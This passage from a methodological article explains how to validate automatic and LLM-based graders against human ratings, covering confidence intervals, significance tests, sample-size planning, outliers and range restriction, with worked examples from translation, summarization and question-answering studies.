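| HotpotQA (facts) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The two human raters agreed on all 80 SimpleQA answers, so the grader's two disagreements with them are probably grader errors. On HotpotQA, the raters disagreed with each other on six answers, which Chauhan and colleagues attribute to ambiguous references.

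These kappas come from a sample with equal numbers of answers that the grader had accepted and rejected, so they don't describe the grader in ordinary use. It accepted 93% of all HotpotQA answers from the two models in the sample. Person 2 disagreed with the grader on seven of the 80 sampled HotpotQA answers. If the grader had accepted all seven, agreement on the full dataset would be about 84% and kappa 0.40. If it had rejected all seven, the figures would be 99% and 0.90. Publishing the confusion matrix for each dataset would narrow these ranges.

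The split by model was meant to show whether the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favored its own answers. Half of the 400 answers were its own and half came from GPT-4o, and kappa hardly differed (0.97 and 0.98 with person 1, 0.92 and 0.93 with person 2). This suggests that the grader made about as many mistakes on one model's answers as on the other's, but it doesn't show whether those mistakes favored either model. A grader that wrongly accepted five of its own answers and wrongly rejected five of GPT-4o's would have about the same kappa for both. A test for favoritism should compare the two models separately on wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

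### Which answers these graders get wrong

LLM graders with references handle plain matches well and have the most trouble with correct answers that look different from the reference. Feng and colleagues tested a right-or-wrong grader on one set of 624 answers, and it wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. On the riddles, each LLM grader rejected 25–29% of the valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply as correct. Overall agreement did not reveal this problem, since kappa between these graders and native speakers was 0.79 to 0.81, about the same as the 0.80 between two native speakers.

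Answers are often less specific than the reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked an LLM grader on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, including some that were consistent with the facts but underspecified, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Its marks therefore gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 62%, compared with 72% from human marks. Accepting a less specific answer is not always right, though. For the German riddle, "9 November" identifies the correct day, but a native speaker marked it wrong because the riddle asks for the name.

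Researchers use different rules for grading partly right answers. When a question has several correct answers, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) counts a response as correct if everything in it is correct, even if it gives only one of those answers. That rule would work poorly for a question that asks for both the source and the mouth of a river. The grader's verdicts matched a human annotator's at least 98% of the time. Because the annotator followed the same guidelines, this agreement shows that the grader applied the rule but doesn't test whether the rule was a good one.

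Hedged answers, such as "I'm not sure, but probably 1912", are hard to grade when the grader can also mark a response as not attempted. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator agreed 84% of the time on whether a model had declined to answer. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only GPT-4o-mini marked the model as having declined. Feng and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by instructing their grader to count a response as an attempt if it expresses doubt but then commits to an answer.

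Some graders can also decline to judge an answer, for instance when the reference is ambiguous. When Feng and colleagues ran four graders twice on the same answers, "cannot judge" was among the least repeatable outputs. Of the answers that received it, 79–89% were correct, so counting them as wrong would understate the accuracy of the model being tested.

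## How little a small sample can show

Each agreement figure in a validation study comes from one sample of outputs, and another sample would have given a different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true values compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

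### Intervals for correlations and rates of agreement

A correlation can't exceed 1, so an estimate of 0.9 can be too high by a lot but too low by only a little. Ronald Fisher's method allows for this by stretching the scale near 1 and −1, building a symmetric interval on the stretched scale and converting its ends back:

$$z_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad r_{\text{low}},\, r_{\text{high}} = \tanh\left(z_r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

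Here $n$ is the number of independent pairs of scores. For a correlation of 0.7 on 50 outputs, $z_r$ is 0.867 and the margin is 0.286. The interval runs from 0.581 to 1.153, which converts back to correlations of 0.52 to 0.82.

| Independent pairs | 95% interval for r = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

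Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many pairs. Rank correlations need a different margin, and *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) lists the adjustments. For Spearman's rho, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2/2}$, so a rho of 0.7 on 50 outputs has an interval of 0.50 to 0.83.

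For a rate of agreement, the textbook interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. It fails on small samples with high agreement. If a grader matches a person on 19 of 20 answers, the formula gives 85% to 105%. If it matches on 30 of 30, the interval has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

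Wilson's 95% interval runs from 76% to 99% for 19 of 20 and from 89% to 100% for 30 of 30. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many kinds of interval in simulations and recommends Wilson's for rates measured on 15 to 100 items.

The LLM grader in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) sorts models' responses by how they handle a request. Its label matched a human rater's for 72 of 105 responses (68.6%), with a Wilson interval of 59% to 77%. That interval accounts only for which responses were sampled, and a different rater could shift the result further.

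### BLEU's five systems

The original study of BLEU had thousands of ratings but a sample size of five, made up of three commercial translation systems and two people. Each translated the same 50 Chinese sentences into English, giving 250 translations. Papineni and colleagues recruited ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese, none of them professional translators, to rate the translations from 1 to 5, which allowed for up to 5,000 ratings.

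BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of BLEU scores and average ratings, from three machines and two people. Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.999 for the English speakers and 0.51 to 0.997 for the Chinese speakers. These intervals assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for such a mixed group.

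Having many ratings made the five averages precise. The English speakers' ratings showed significant differences between each pair of neighboring systems in the ranking. But more ratings of the same five systems can't show how BLEU would score a sixth.

The 0.99 correlation was also not a fully independent test. Papineni and colleagues let BLEU count sequences of up to four words, and they report that this limit gave the best correlation with the English speakers' ratings. They also preferred the geometric mean partly because it correlated slightly better than an ordinary average. These choices probably had little effect on the correlation, since limits of three and five words gave comparable results.

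BLEU ranked the five systems in the same order as the judges. A random ranking would do so once in 120 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Papineni's *Machine Translation Evaluation* then reported correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 for translation from Arabic, French and Spanish. Several results this high are much better evidence than one, but Papineni does not give the number of systems behind them, which is needed to compute confidence intervals.

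Some studies still compare only five systems. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models interpret excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. An LLM grader scored all 3,560 interpretations, and people rated 60 of them. Across the five models, the Spearman correlation between the grader's average scores and the human averages was 0.60. The confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 0.98, so the data are consistent with almost any correlation.

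The team suggests using such graders to eliminate weak models, because the grader and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom. The suggestion may well be right, but this agreement is weak evidence for it, since a random ranking would pick the same bottom two one time in ten.

### What counts as the sample size

A study needs a large sample of whatever its claim generalizes to, whether that is new systems or new questions. Extra ratings of the same systems or questions are not independent evidence, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

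In *BLUEX v2*, a benchmark of Brazilian entrance exams, Santos and colleagues validated their LLM grader on 200 verdicts and found 89.5% agreement. But the verdicts cover only 11 subquestions, each answered by the same five models and graded on several criteria. A grader that misapplies one criterion could misjudge all five answers.

If the verdicts were independent, the Wilson interval would be 84% to 93%. A standard formula from survey research shows how much dependence matters:

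$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

Here $m$ is the number of verdicts per subquestion, about 18, and $c$ is the correlation between the grader's errors on the same subquestion. With a modest $c$ of 0.1, the 200 verdicts carry as much information as about 74 independent ones, and the interval widens to 80% to 95%. With a $c$ of 1, they would carry only as much as 11. The sample also covers only about 11 of the full benchmark's 919 subquestions, which span nine subjects, so it can hardly show whether the grader does worse in, say, chemistry.

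*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) has a similar problem. Nineteen students each rated eight mathematics answers in each of two conditions, and the study computed Cohen's kappa over all pairs of human and LLM judgements. There were up to 152 human judgements per condition, but they came from only 40 questions.

Ratings by the same person are also related, because a strict rater is strict throughout. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, accounts for this by computing intervals clustered by annotator, which treat each person's ratings as a group.

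### Resampling systems, items or both

Fisher's formula doesn't account for such groups. The bootstrap is more flexible: it treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, draws many new samples from it with replacement, and recomputes the correlation on each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Scores in a validation study form a grid, with a row for each system and a column for each item, so a new sample can redraw the items, the systems, or both. Redrawing only the items shows how the result might change with new items but the same systems, and redrawing only the systems does the reverse. Redrawing both covers the usual use of a grader, which is scoring new systems on new items.

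Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared these options on three collections of rated summaries. They repeatedly split the systems and documents in half at random, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table shows the percentage of splits in which it did, for the system-level Pearson correlation of QAEval, a grader that turns the reference into questions and checks whether the summary answers them.

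| Method | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Redraw inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Redraw systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Redraw both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend redrawing both inputs and systems because the resulting intervals contain the correlation from the other half of the data closest to 95% of the time. That target is too strict, since the correlation in the other half is itself a noisy estimate. Under ideal conditions, a correct 95% interval contains the result of an equally large second study only about 83% of the time. By that standard, redrawing both gives intervals that are somewhat too wide, and Fisher's formula does better than it first appears. Redrawing only the inputs still gives intervals that are clearly too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty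 from which systems were included in the study.

The resulting intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts word pairs, the system-level Kendall correlation had an interval of 0.49 to 0.74 on the collection with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 with 16 systems. The wider interval means that ROUGE-2 might put from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues also found large intervals in their own summary ratings, although using more documents narrowed them.

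The bootstrap doesn't remove the problem of a small sample. A bootstrap resample of five systems contains only 3.4 different systems on average. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals for averages over fewer than 100 items, because most types of bootstrap interval were too narrow in simulations. Bootstrap intervals for correlations across a handful of systems are unlikely to be more reliable.

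### Testing whether one grader is better than another

Researchers often report that a correlation is "significant", usually meaning that it is statistically distinguishable from zero. With 200 independent outputs, even a correlation of 0.14 meets that standard, though it is far too weak to justify replacing human raters with the grader.

A more useful test is whether a new grader beats an existing one. Comparing their separate confidence intervals is a poor way to test this, because both graders scored the same outputs and their correlations share some sampling error. If two graders have correlations of 0.80 and 0.70 with human ratings of 50 outputs, their intervals are 0.67 to 0.88 and 0.52 to 0.82, which overlap a lot.

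The Williams test also uses the correlation between the graders. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for their correlations with the human ratings and $r_{12}$ for their correlation with each other,

$$t = \frac{(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}, \qquad K = 1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}.$$

If the true correlations are equal, $t$ follows Student's t-distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. When the graders have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, a gap of 0.10 gives a $t$ of 2.56 and a p-value of about 0.01, which is good evidence of a difference. When their correlation is only 0.6, the same gap gives a $t$ of 1.37 and a p-value of about 0.18, which is weak evidence.

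The Williams test assumes normally distributed scores, and it has little power to detect differences between low correlations. Deutsch, Dror and Roth illustrate this with 231 comparisons between graders of German–English translation from WMT's 2019 study. The system-level correlations averaged 0.9, and the test found 81 significant differences. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, the test found only 3.

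A permutation test, like the one Gao and colleagues ran by randomly swapping two graders' scores, doesn't require normally distributed scores. To compare it with the Williams test, Deutsch, Dror and Roth deliberately weakened ROUGE by ignoring some of each summary's words. The Williams test almost never detected the difference between the two versions, and the permutation test detected it far more often.

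In permutation tests comparing ROUGE with nine other graders, only QAEval and BERTScore were significantly better in several of the settings, and no other grader beat ROUGE consistently. QAEval's lead over ROUGE-2 on the collection with 58 systems also disappeared when Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient replaced Pearson's r. Some of the largest collections then available were therefore too small to settle whether the other graders were better than ROUGE.

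An efficient way to compare two graders that give right-or-wrong verdicts is to have humans label mostly the answers they disagree on, since the answers they agree on can't show which grader is better. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, along with 252 of the responses they agreed on, without seeing either verdict.

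The human sided with DeepSeek in about three out of five disagreements. If the graders were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Yet their overall agreement with the human was almost the same, at 91.4% and 90.0%. With 504 randomly chosen responses, each figure would have had a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so comparing their separate intervals would not have revealed the difference. However, one person provided all the labels, and another might have sided with Claude more often.

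### How small samples lead to overclaiming

Correlations measured on a small sample are noisy, so a team that tries several versions of a grader and reports only the best result tends to overstate its correlation with human ratings. Suppose ten prompts for an LLM grader all have a true correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. On 50 outputs, the best of the ten would typically show about 0.80 if their errors were independent. Real prompts tend to make similar errors on the same outputs, so the inflation is usually smaller.

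The option that scores best on a small sample may also not be the best overall. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets, scored them on 120 tickets, and then repeatedly drew 20 of those tickets at random. In 43% of the draws, the prompt that scored best on the 20 tickets was not the best on all 120. Arawjo tested prompts for the model doing the task, but choosing a grader's prompt carries the same risk.

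*Justified or Just Convincing?* used its 40 questions to compare three LLM graders, with and without a thinking mode, and choose the ones closest to the human raters. The chosen graders' kappa on those same questions is therefore probably a little too high. Santos and colleagues revised their grader's prompt over several rounds after studying where the grader disagreed with human annotations. If any of those annotations were among the 200 used for validation, the 89.5% is also too high.

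The remedy is to revise the grader on one sample and test it on another. The *Poli-Bias* team revised its grader's prompt on 20 pairs of responses, in at most two rounds, and decided in advance what would count as an improvement. It set aside another 179 pairs until the prompt was final, then scored them once. The annotators had seen an earlier grader's assessments when they labeled these pairs, so the team relied on a separate blind study for its main validation.

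Reporting only the best of several criteria has the same effect as reporting only the best prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, the 2026 review, lists 13 correlations between LLM graders and experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94. The highest is for DeepSeek-R1 on "behavior", one of five dimensions in a scheme for rating psychological safety, and a reader who sees only that figure learns little about the other four. In another study in the review, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

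Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the range. If every study had 50 independent pairs and a true correlation equal to the median, 0.69, about 95% of the results would fall between 0.51 and 0.81. Differences between tasks probably account for much of the remaining variation. The median may be too high if the studies tended to report their better results.

The interview study shows how easily a significant result can turn up by chance. Han, Shin and colleagues compared five automatic scores with three human criteria and their average, which gives 20 correlations, each calculated over the same five models. Two positive correlations reached 0.90, with a reported p-value of 0.04. Even if the automatic scores and human ratings were unrelated, one of 20 tests would, on average, give a p-value below 0.05.

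The p-value of 0.04 is also an approximation, and it is inaccurate for only five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. Five of those rankings give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90, and another five give −0.90 or lower, so the exact two-sided p-value is 10/120, or about 0.08. The study also left two of the five measures out of its overall automatic score because they correlated negatively with the human criteria, so the results influenced which measures the score included.

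Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a correlation coefficient. On one of the datasets that Gao and colleagues used to compare correlation measures, the average p-value for system-level comparisons of two graders was 0.10 with Pearson's r and 0.65 with Kendall's coefficient. A team that tried both could choose the result that made the graders look more different or more alike.

Another mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as proof that two things are the same. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether language models give in to misleading arguments. On 30 responses, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395, and the LLM grader agreed with each of them at a kappa between 0.405 and 0.469. The study takes this as a sign that most errors come from ambiguous cases and not from a systematic failure of the grader. That may be true, but with 30 responses the confidence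 interval for a kappa of 0.395 is roughly 0.07 to 0.72, so a much better or much worse grader could easily have produced the same figures.

*BLUEX v2* makes a similar mistake. Santos and colleagues first write that they found no evidence of systematic leniency towards any family of models, but later that their validation "shows no cross-family bias". The validation had only about 40 verdicts for each of five models. Even if these were independent, a difference of 13 percentage points between two models' agreement rates could be statistically insignificant.

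Showing that two things are about equal requires an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. If a difference of 5 points would matter, an interval of −2 to +3 supports equivalence, while −10 to +12 is inconclusive. Both intervals include zero, so neither difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

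### Planning the sample size

The number of ratings to collect depends on the claim. Suppose a team expects a correlation of about 0.7 and wants an 80% chance that the lower end of its 95% interval will be above some minimum, $r_0$. Fisher's formula gives the number of independent pairs:

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.7)-\operatorname{artanh}(r_0)}\right)^2$$

| Claim about the true correlation | Independent pairs needed |
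|---|---|
| Above 0 | 14 |
| Above 0.5 | 81 |
| Above 0.6 | 262 |
| Above 0.65 | 931 |

A pilot study helps to choose the expected value, which should allow for noise in the ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had raters score 18 submissions first, then used the intraclass correlation of their scores in a power analysis with a target of 80%, which led to 54 submissions per task. This is better than picking a round number, but an estimate from 18 submissions is very uncertain, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a more pessimistic value.

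A team that wants to make a claim about each model, language or subject also needs a large enough sample of each. That study checked whether its LLM grader treated submissions produced with GPT and Claude models differently. An even split would leave 27 submissions per family for each task, and a correlation of 0.7 on 27 submissions has an interval of 0.44 to 0.85.

If several ratings come from the same question, the required number grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)c$, from the formula for dependent ratings. With $m=5$ answers per question and $c=0.2$, the 262 pairs become about 472. Rating one or two answers to each of many questions is usually more efficient than rating many answers to a few. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends measuring how much of the variation comes from the items, from repeated runs and from the order in which the grader sees the answers. A team could then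 spend its budget on reducing the largest source of noise.

A system-level correlation has one data point per system, and few teams can collect hundreds of systems. With 20 systems, roughly the number per language pair in WMT's 2025 study, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.96. A team with five systems can report how the grader ranked those five but has little basis for claims about how it would rank others.

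Measuring a rate of agreement takes a similar number of answers. For a rate of about 90%, getting within 3 percentage points takes about 385 independent answers. Choosing between two graders takes fewer human labels if people label only the answers on which the graders disagree. About 194 disagreements give an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 split. If the graders disagree on 8.4% of answers, as DeepSeek and Claude did, both would have to grade about 2,300 answers to produce that many disagreements.

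When the budget doesn't allow a larger sample, the study has to make narrower claims. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether models anticipate what users need. Its validation study had only about four items for each combination of model and type of situation, too few to estimate agreement for each model. The paper therefore claims only that its LLM grader is good enough for comparing overall pass rates, not that it could replace human raters. It also reports that kappa was 0.50 without a rater excluded by its preregistered quality check and 0.48 with that rater, so the exclusion made little difference.

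## Why a correlation may not carry over to other systems, tasks and criteria

A bigger sample makes a correlation more precise, but only for outputs like those in the sample. The same grader can agree much better or worse with people when the systems, the task or the rated quality changes. BLEU's formula has hardly changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human ratings at WMT changed every year from 2006 to 2016, for translation between English and German in both directions. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest a reason for the mostly low correlations up to 2012. Some of the strong systems of that time used hand-written rules, and BLEU tends to give such systems low scores. Few rule-based systems remained by 2016, and most graders correlate highly with human ratings of the neural systems that came later.

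### One very bad system

Mathur and colleagues reanalyzed WMT's 2019 study, which typically had 10 to 15 systems per language pair. English–German had 22, including two outliers. They repeatedly drew ten of the 22 at random and computed Pearson's r between the systems' average grader scores and their average human ratings. Whenever the ten included the worst system, the correlations were all above 0.97, so BLEU looked about as good as much more sophisticated graders. When the ten included neither outlier, the correlations depended more on which systems were drawn, and YiSi-1 usually did much better than BLEU.

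The table shows what happened to four graders when the team removed the outliers from the full set of systems.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | chrF | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English–Finnish | 12 → 11 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.48 |
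| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

YiSi-2 works like YiSi-1 but compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference. Its correlation with human ratings for English–German was 0.92, but only because it gave a low score to one very bad system. Across the other 20 systems, its scores had no relation to the human ratings.

An outlier can also make a grader look worse than it is. For Gujarati–English, most graders scored the outlier too high, and removing it raised their correlations. That mistake is evidence against the graders, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. It is safer to report the correlations with and without them.

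They identify outliers from the human scores alone, because a system with an odd combination of human and grader scores may simply be one that the grader misjudged. The usual approach is to flag any score several standard deviations from the mean, but an extreme score shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. Mathur and colleagues use medians instead. With $s$ for the systems' human scores,

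$$\mathrm{MAD} = 1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\big(|s-\mathrm{median}(s)|\big), \qquad z = \frac{s-\mathrm{median}(s)}{\mathrm{MAD}},$$

and they drop any system whose $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The factor 1.483 makes the MAD (median absolute deviation) comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the six answers A to F from the section on correlation coefficients were six systems, with human scores of 10, 60, 65, 70, 70 and 85. The median is 67.5 and the median distance from it is 5, so the MAD is 7.4. System A has a $z$ of −7.8 and is excluded, while F has a $z$ of 2.4 and is kept. The ordinary method would have kept A, which is only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. With six systems, no score can be more than about 2.04 standard deviations from the mean. Removing A lowers Pearson's r from 0.91 to −0.14, as shown earlier.

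### When all the systems are good

Someone choosing between today's best models needs a grader that can tell good models from each other, not just from terrible ones. The organizers of the 2019 study therefore also computed correlations for the best systems only. For 7 of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they narrowed the list, and it was near zero or negative for the top four systems.

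Mathur and colleagues were not convinced by this apparent evidence that graders fail on strong systems. If graders did fail on them, the correlation should have dropped sharply in the four language pairs where the best systems were close to human quality. It dropped for English–German and German–English, but stayed the same for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also dropped for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

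The team then computed correlations over groups of four adjacent systems, moving up the ranking. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was about 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and about −1 for the top four. The two groups share three systems, which presumably had nearly equal scores, so the fourth system determined the sign of the correlation. Correlations over four systems are even less stable than the five-system correlations discussed earlier, and they can't show whether BLEU works on strong systems.

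Even with plenty of data, correlations can also be expected to be lower among similar systems, because the differences in quality are smaller relative to the grader's errors. Suppose the human scores for a set of outputs have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the grader's score is the human score plus an error with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The correlation is $20/\sqrt{20^2+9.7^2}$, or 0.90. If the human scores for a new set have a standard deviation of 6 points and the grader's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to $6/\sqrt{6^2+9.7^2}$, or 0.53.

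Psychologists call this range restriction. If $r$ is the correlation in the full set and $u$ is the new standard deviation of the human scores divided by the old one, the correlation in the narrower set is

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

| Spread of quality, compared with the full set | If r was 0.9 | If r was 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.37 |
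| 50% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The formula assumes a straight-line relation and errors of the same size at every level of quality. It also works for values of $u$ above 1, which is roughly the case when a few very bad systems are added to a set of good ones.

Noise in the human ratings makes the problem worse, because raters don't become more consistent when the outputs become more alike. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the noise ceiling is 0.89. If the standard deviation of true quality then shrinks to 30% of its original value and the noise stays the same, the reliability falls to 0.26 and the ceiling to 0.51, so even a perfect grader would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.51.

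The formula comes from research on entrance exams, where psychologists use it in the opposite direction. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the example of Austrian medical schools, which have no later results for the applicants they rejected. Exam scores correlate less with later success among admitted students than they would among all applicants, so researchers correct the correlation upwards. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people who were admitted.

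The same correction would often be inappropriate for graders. An entrance exam has to sort all the applicants, so the correlation among all of them matters. But a team comparing four strong models needs to know how well the grader ranks strong models, so the low correlation is the relevant one.

The same effect appears in a larger study of summaries. Maxime Peyrard concluded in 2019 that graders disagree strongly with each other about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis with about 419 machine-made summaries for each of nearly 11,000 news articles. They split each article's summaries into low, middle and top bands by average grader score. Kendall's tau between BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.70 over all the summaries, but only 0.32 in the low band, 0.41 in the middle and 0.36 at the top. Other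 pairs of graders also agreed less within a band, with no clear trend from low to high, so the width of the score range mattered more than the level of quality.

This evidence is indirect because Bhandari and colleagues compared graders with each other, not with people. Their method also creates some of the disagreement. If several summaries have about the same average score, any summary that one grader rates higher must get lower scores from the others. But this affects all three bands, so it doesn't explain why the top band looks no worse than the rest.

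### Newer models

*References Matter* (2025) compared graders with human ratings on two collections of summaries. SummEval contains summaries of 100 news articles by 16 pre-LLM systems. GUMSum has 48 documents in 12 genres, with summaries by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two smaller LLMs. For single summaries, the correlations were weak on SummEval and generally lower still on GUMSum. Adding reference summaries improved the correlations on SummEval but not on GUMSum.

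Range restriction could explain much of this drop. Three raters scored the GUMSum summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the four models' averages all fell between 4.07 and 4.82. On fluency, the best and worst models differed by only 0.14 points. With nearly every summary rated 4 or 5, there was little variation for a grader to predict.

But the graders may also have become less accurate. A reference-based grader gives text a lower score the further it is from the reference, which makes less sense once models write as well as the people who wrote the references. The GUMSum data can't separate the two explanations, and the collections also differ in genre, raters and references. A simple test would be to recompute the correlations using only the SummEval summaries that people rated between 4 and 5. If they fell to the GUMSum level, range restriction would be enough to explain the difference.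 A better test would be to collect human ratings, in the same way as the original ones, for the LLM summaries that the same study generated from SummEval articles. This would allow a comparison of old and new systems on identical articles.

*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes clearer evidence of a real loss of accuracy, from a 2022 comparison between GPT-3 and the best models fine-tuned for summarization. People preferred GPT-3's summaries, but automatic graders scored them much lower. Range restriction is an unlikely explanation, because it makes a ranking noisier but doesn't consistently put the better system last. A likely cause is that the fine-tuned models had learned to imitate the style of the references and GPT-3 had not.

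If the correlation has fallen only because the outputs vary less in quality, the grader can still catch bad outputs, and averaging over more items can still show which system is better. More items won't help if the grader is biased against the way new models write. A team can tell these cases apart by checking the size of the grader's errors as well as the correlation. Range restriction leaves the errors as large as before, while a grader that has become less accurate makes larger ones.

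Graders can work well even on good outputs. In WMT's official 2026 results, which *Hy-MT3* reprints, the best LLM graders agreed closely with human raters on which systems were better. Mathur and colleagues also cite earlier work on single sentences, which found that graders were better at distinguishing between good translations than between bad ones.

### Other tasks

For a short factual question, similarity to the reference is often a fair substitute for correctness, because an answer such as "1912" can be written in only a few ways. But an excellent story or conversational reply can share almost nothing with the reference, so a grader validated on short answers may be useless for longer ones. Yang and colleagues found that papers on question answering still rely heavily on exact match, even as answers become more open-ended. In the tests by Feng and colleagues described earlier, exact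 match wrongly rejected a much larger share of correct answers in the set that included many chatbot answers.

Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, tested the same graders on summaries, dialogue and data-to-text (turning structured records into sentences). The table gives some of their Spearman correlations with human ratings of single outputs. Coherence is how well organized a text is, and consistency is whether its facts match the input. BARTScore uses no reference and measures how likely a language model is to produce the output from the source.

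| Criterion | Dataset | Task | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Newsroom | news summaries | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Coherence | USR-Persona | dialogue | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Consistency | QAGS-CNN | news summaries | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | QAGS-XSUM | news summaries | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Fluency | Newsroom | news summaries | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
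| Fluency | WebNLG | data-to-text | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

BARTScore was far better than BERTScore at judging the coherence of news summaries, but it was useless for dialogue. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a conversation allows so many good replies that the underlying language model can't predict them all. So even the ranking of two graders may not carry over to a new task.

The difference in correlation between the two QAGS datasets is more worrying, because the task and the criterion are the same. BERTScore's correlation was 0.51 on summaries of CNN articles and slightly negative on XSUM, another news collection. One difference is that XSUM's references are more abstractive, meaning they use more words that don't appear in the article. Bhandari and colleagues found that graders also agree less with each other when references are abstractive. But the references can't be the whole explanation,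 since BARTScore doesn't use them and its correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.16.

Metrics' correlations with human ratings vary across data-to-text datasets, and Sheng and colleagues attribute some of this variation to how closely the outputs resemble the references. In WebNLG, the outputs and references are similar in style. SFHOT and SFRES include outputs from handcrafted systems that write in fixed formulas, and BERTScore's correlations with fluency on these datasets were only 0.16 and 0.18.

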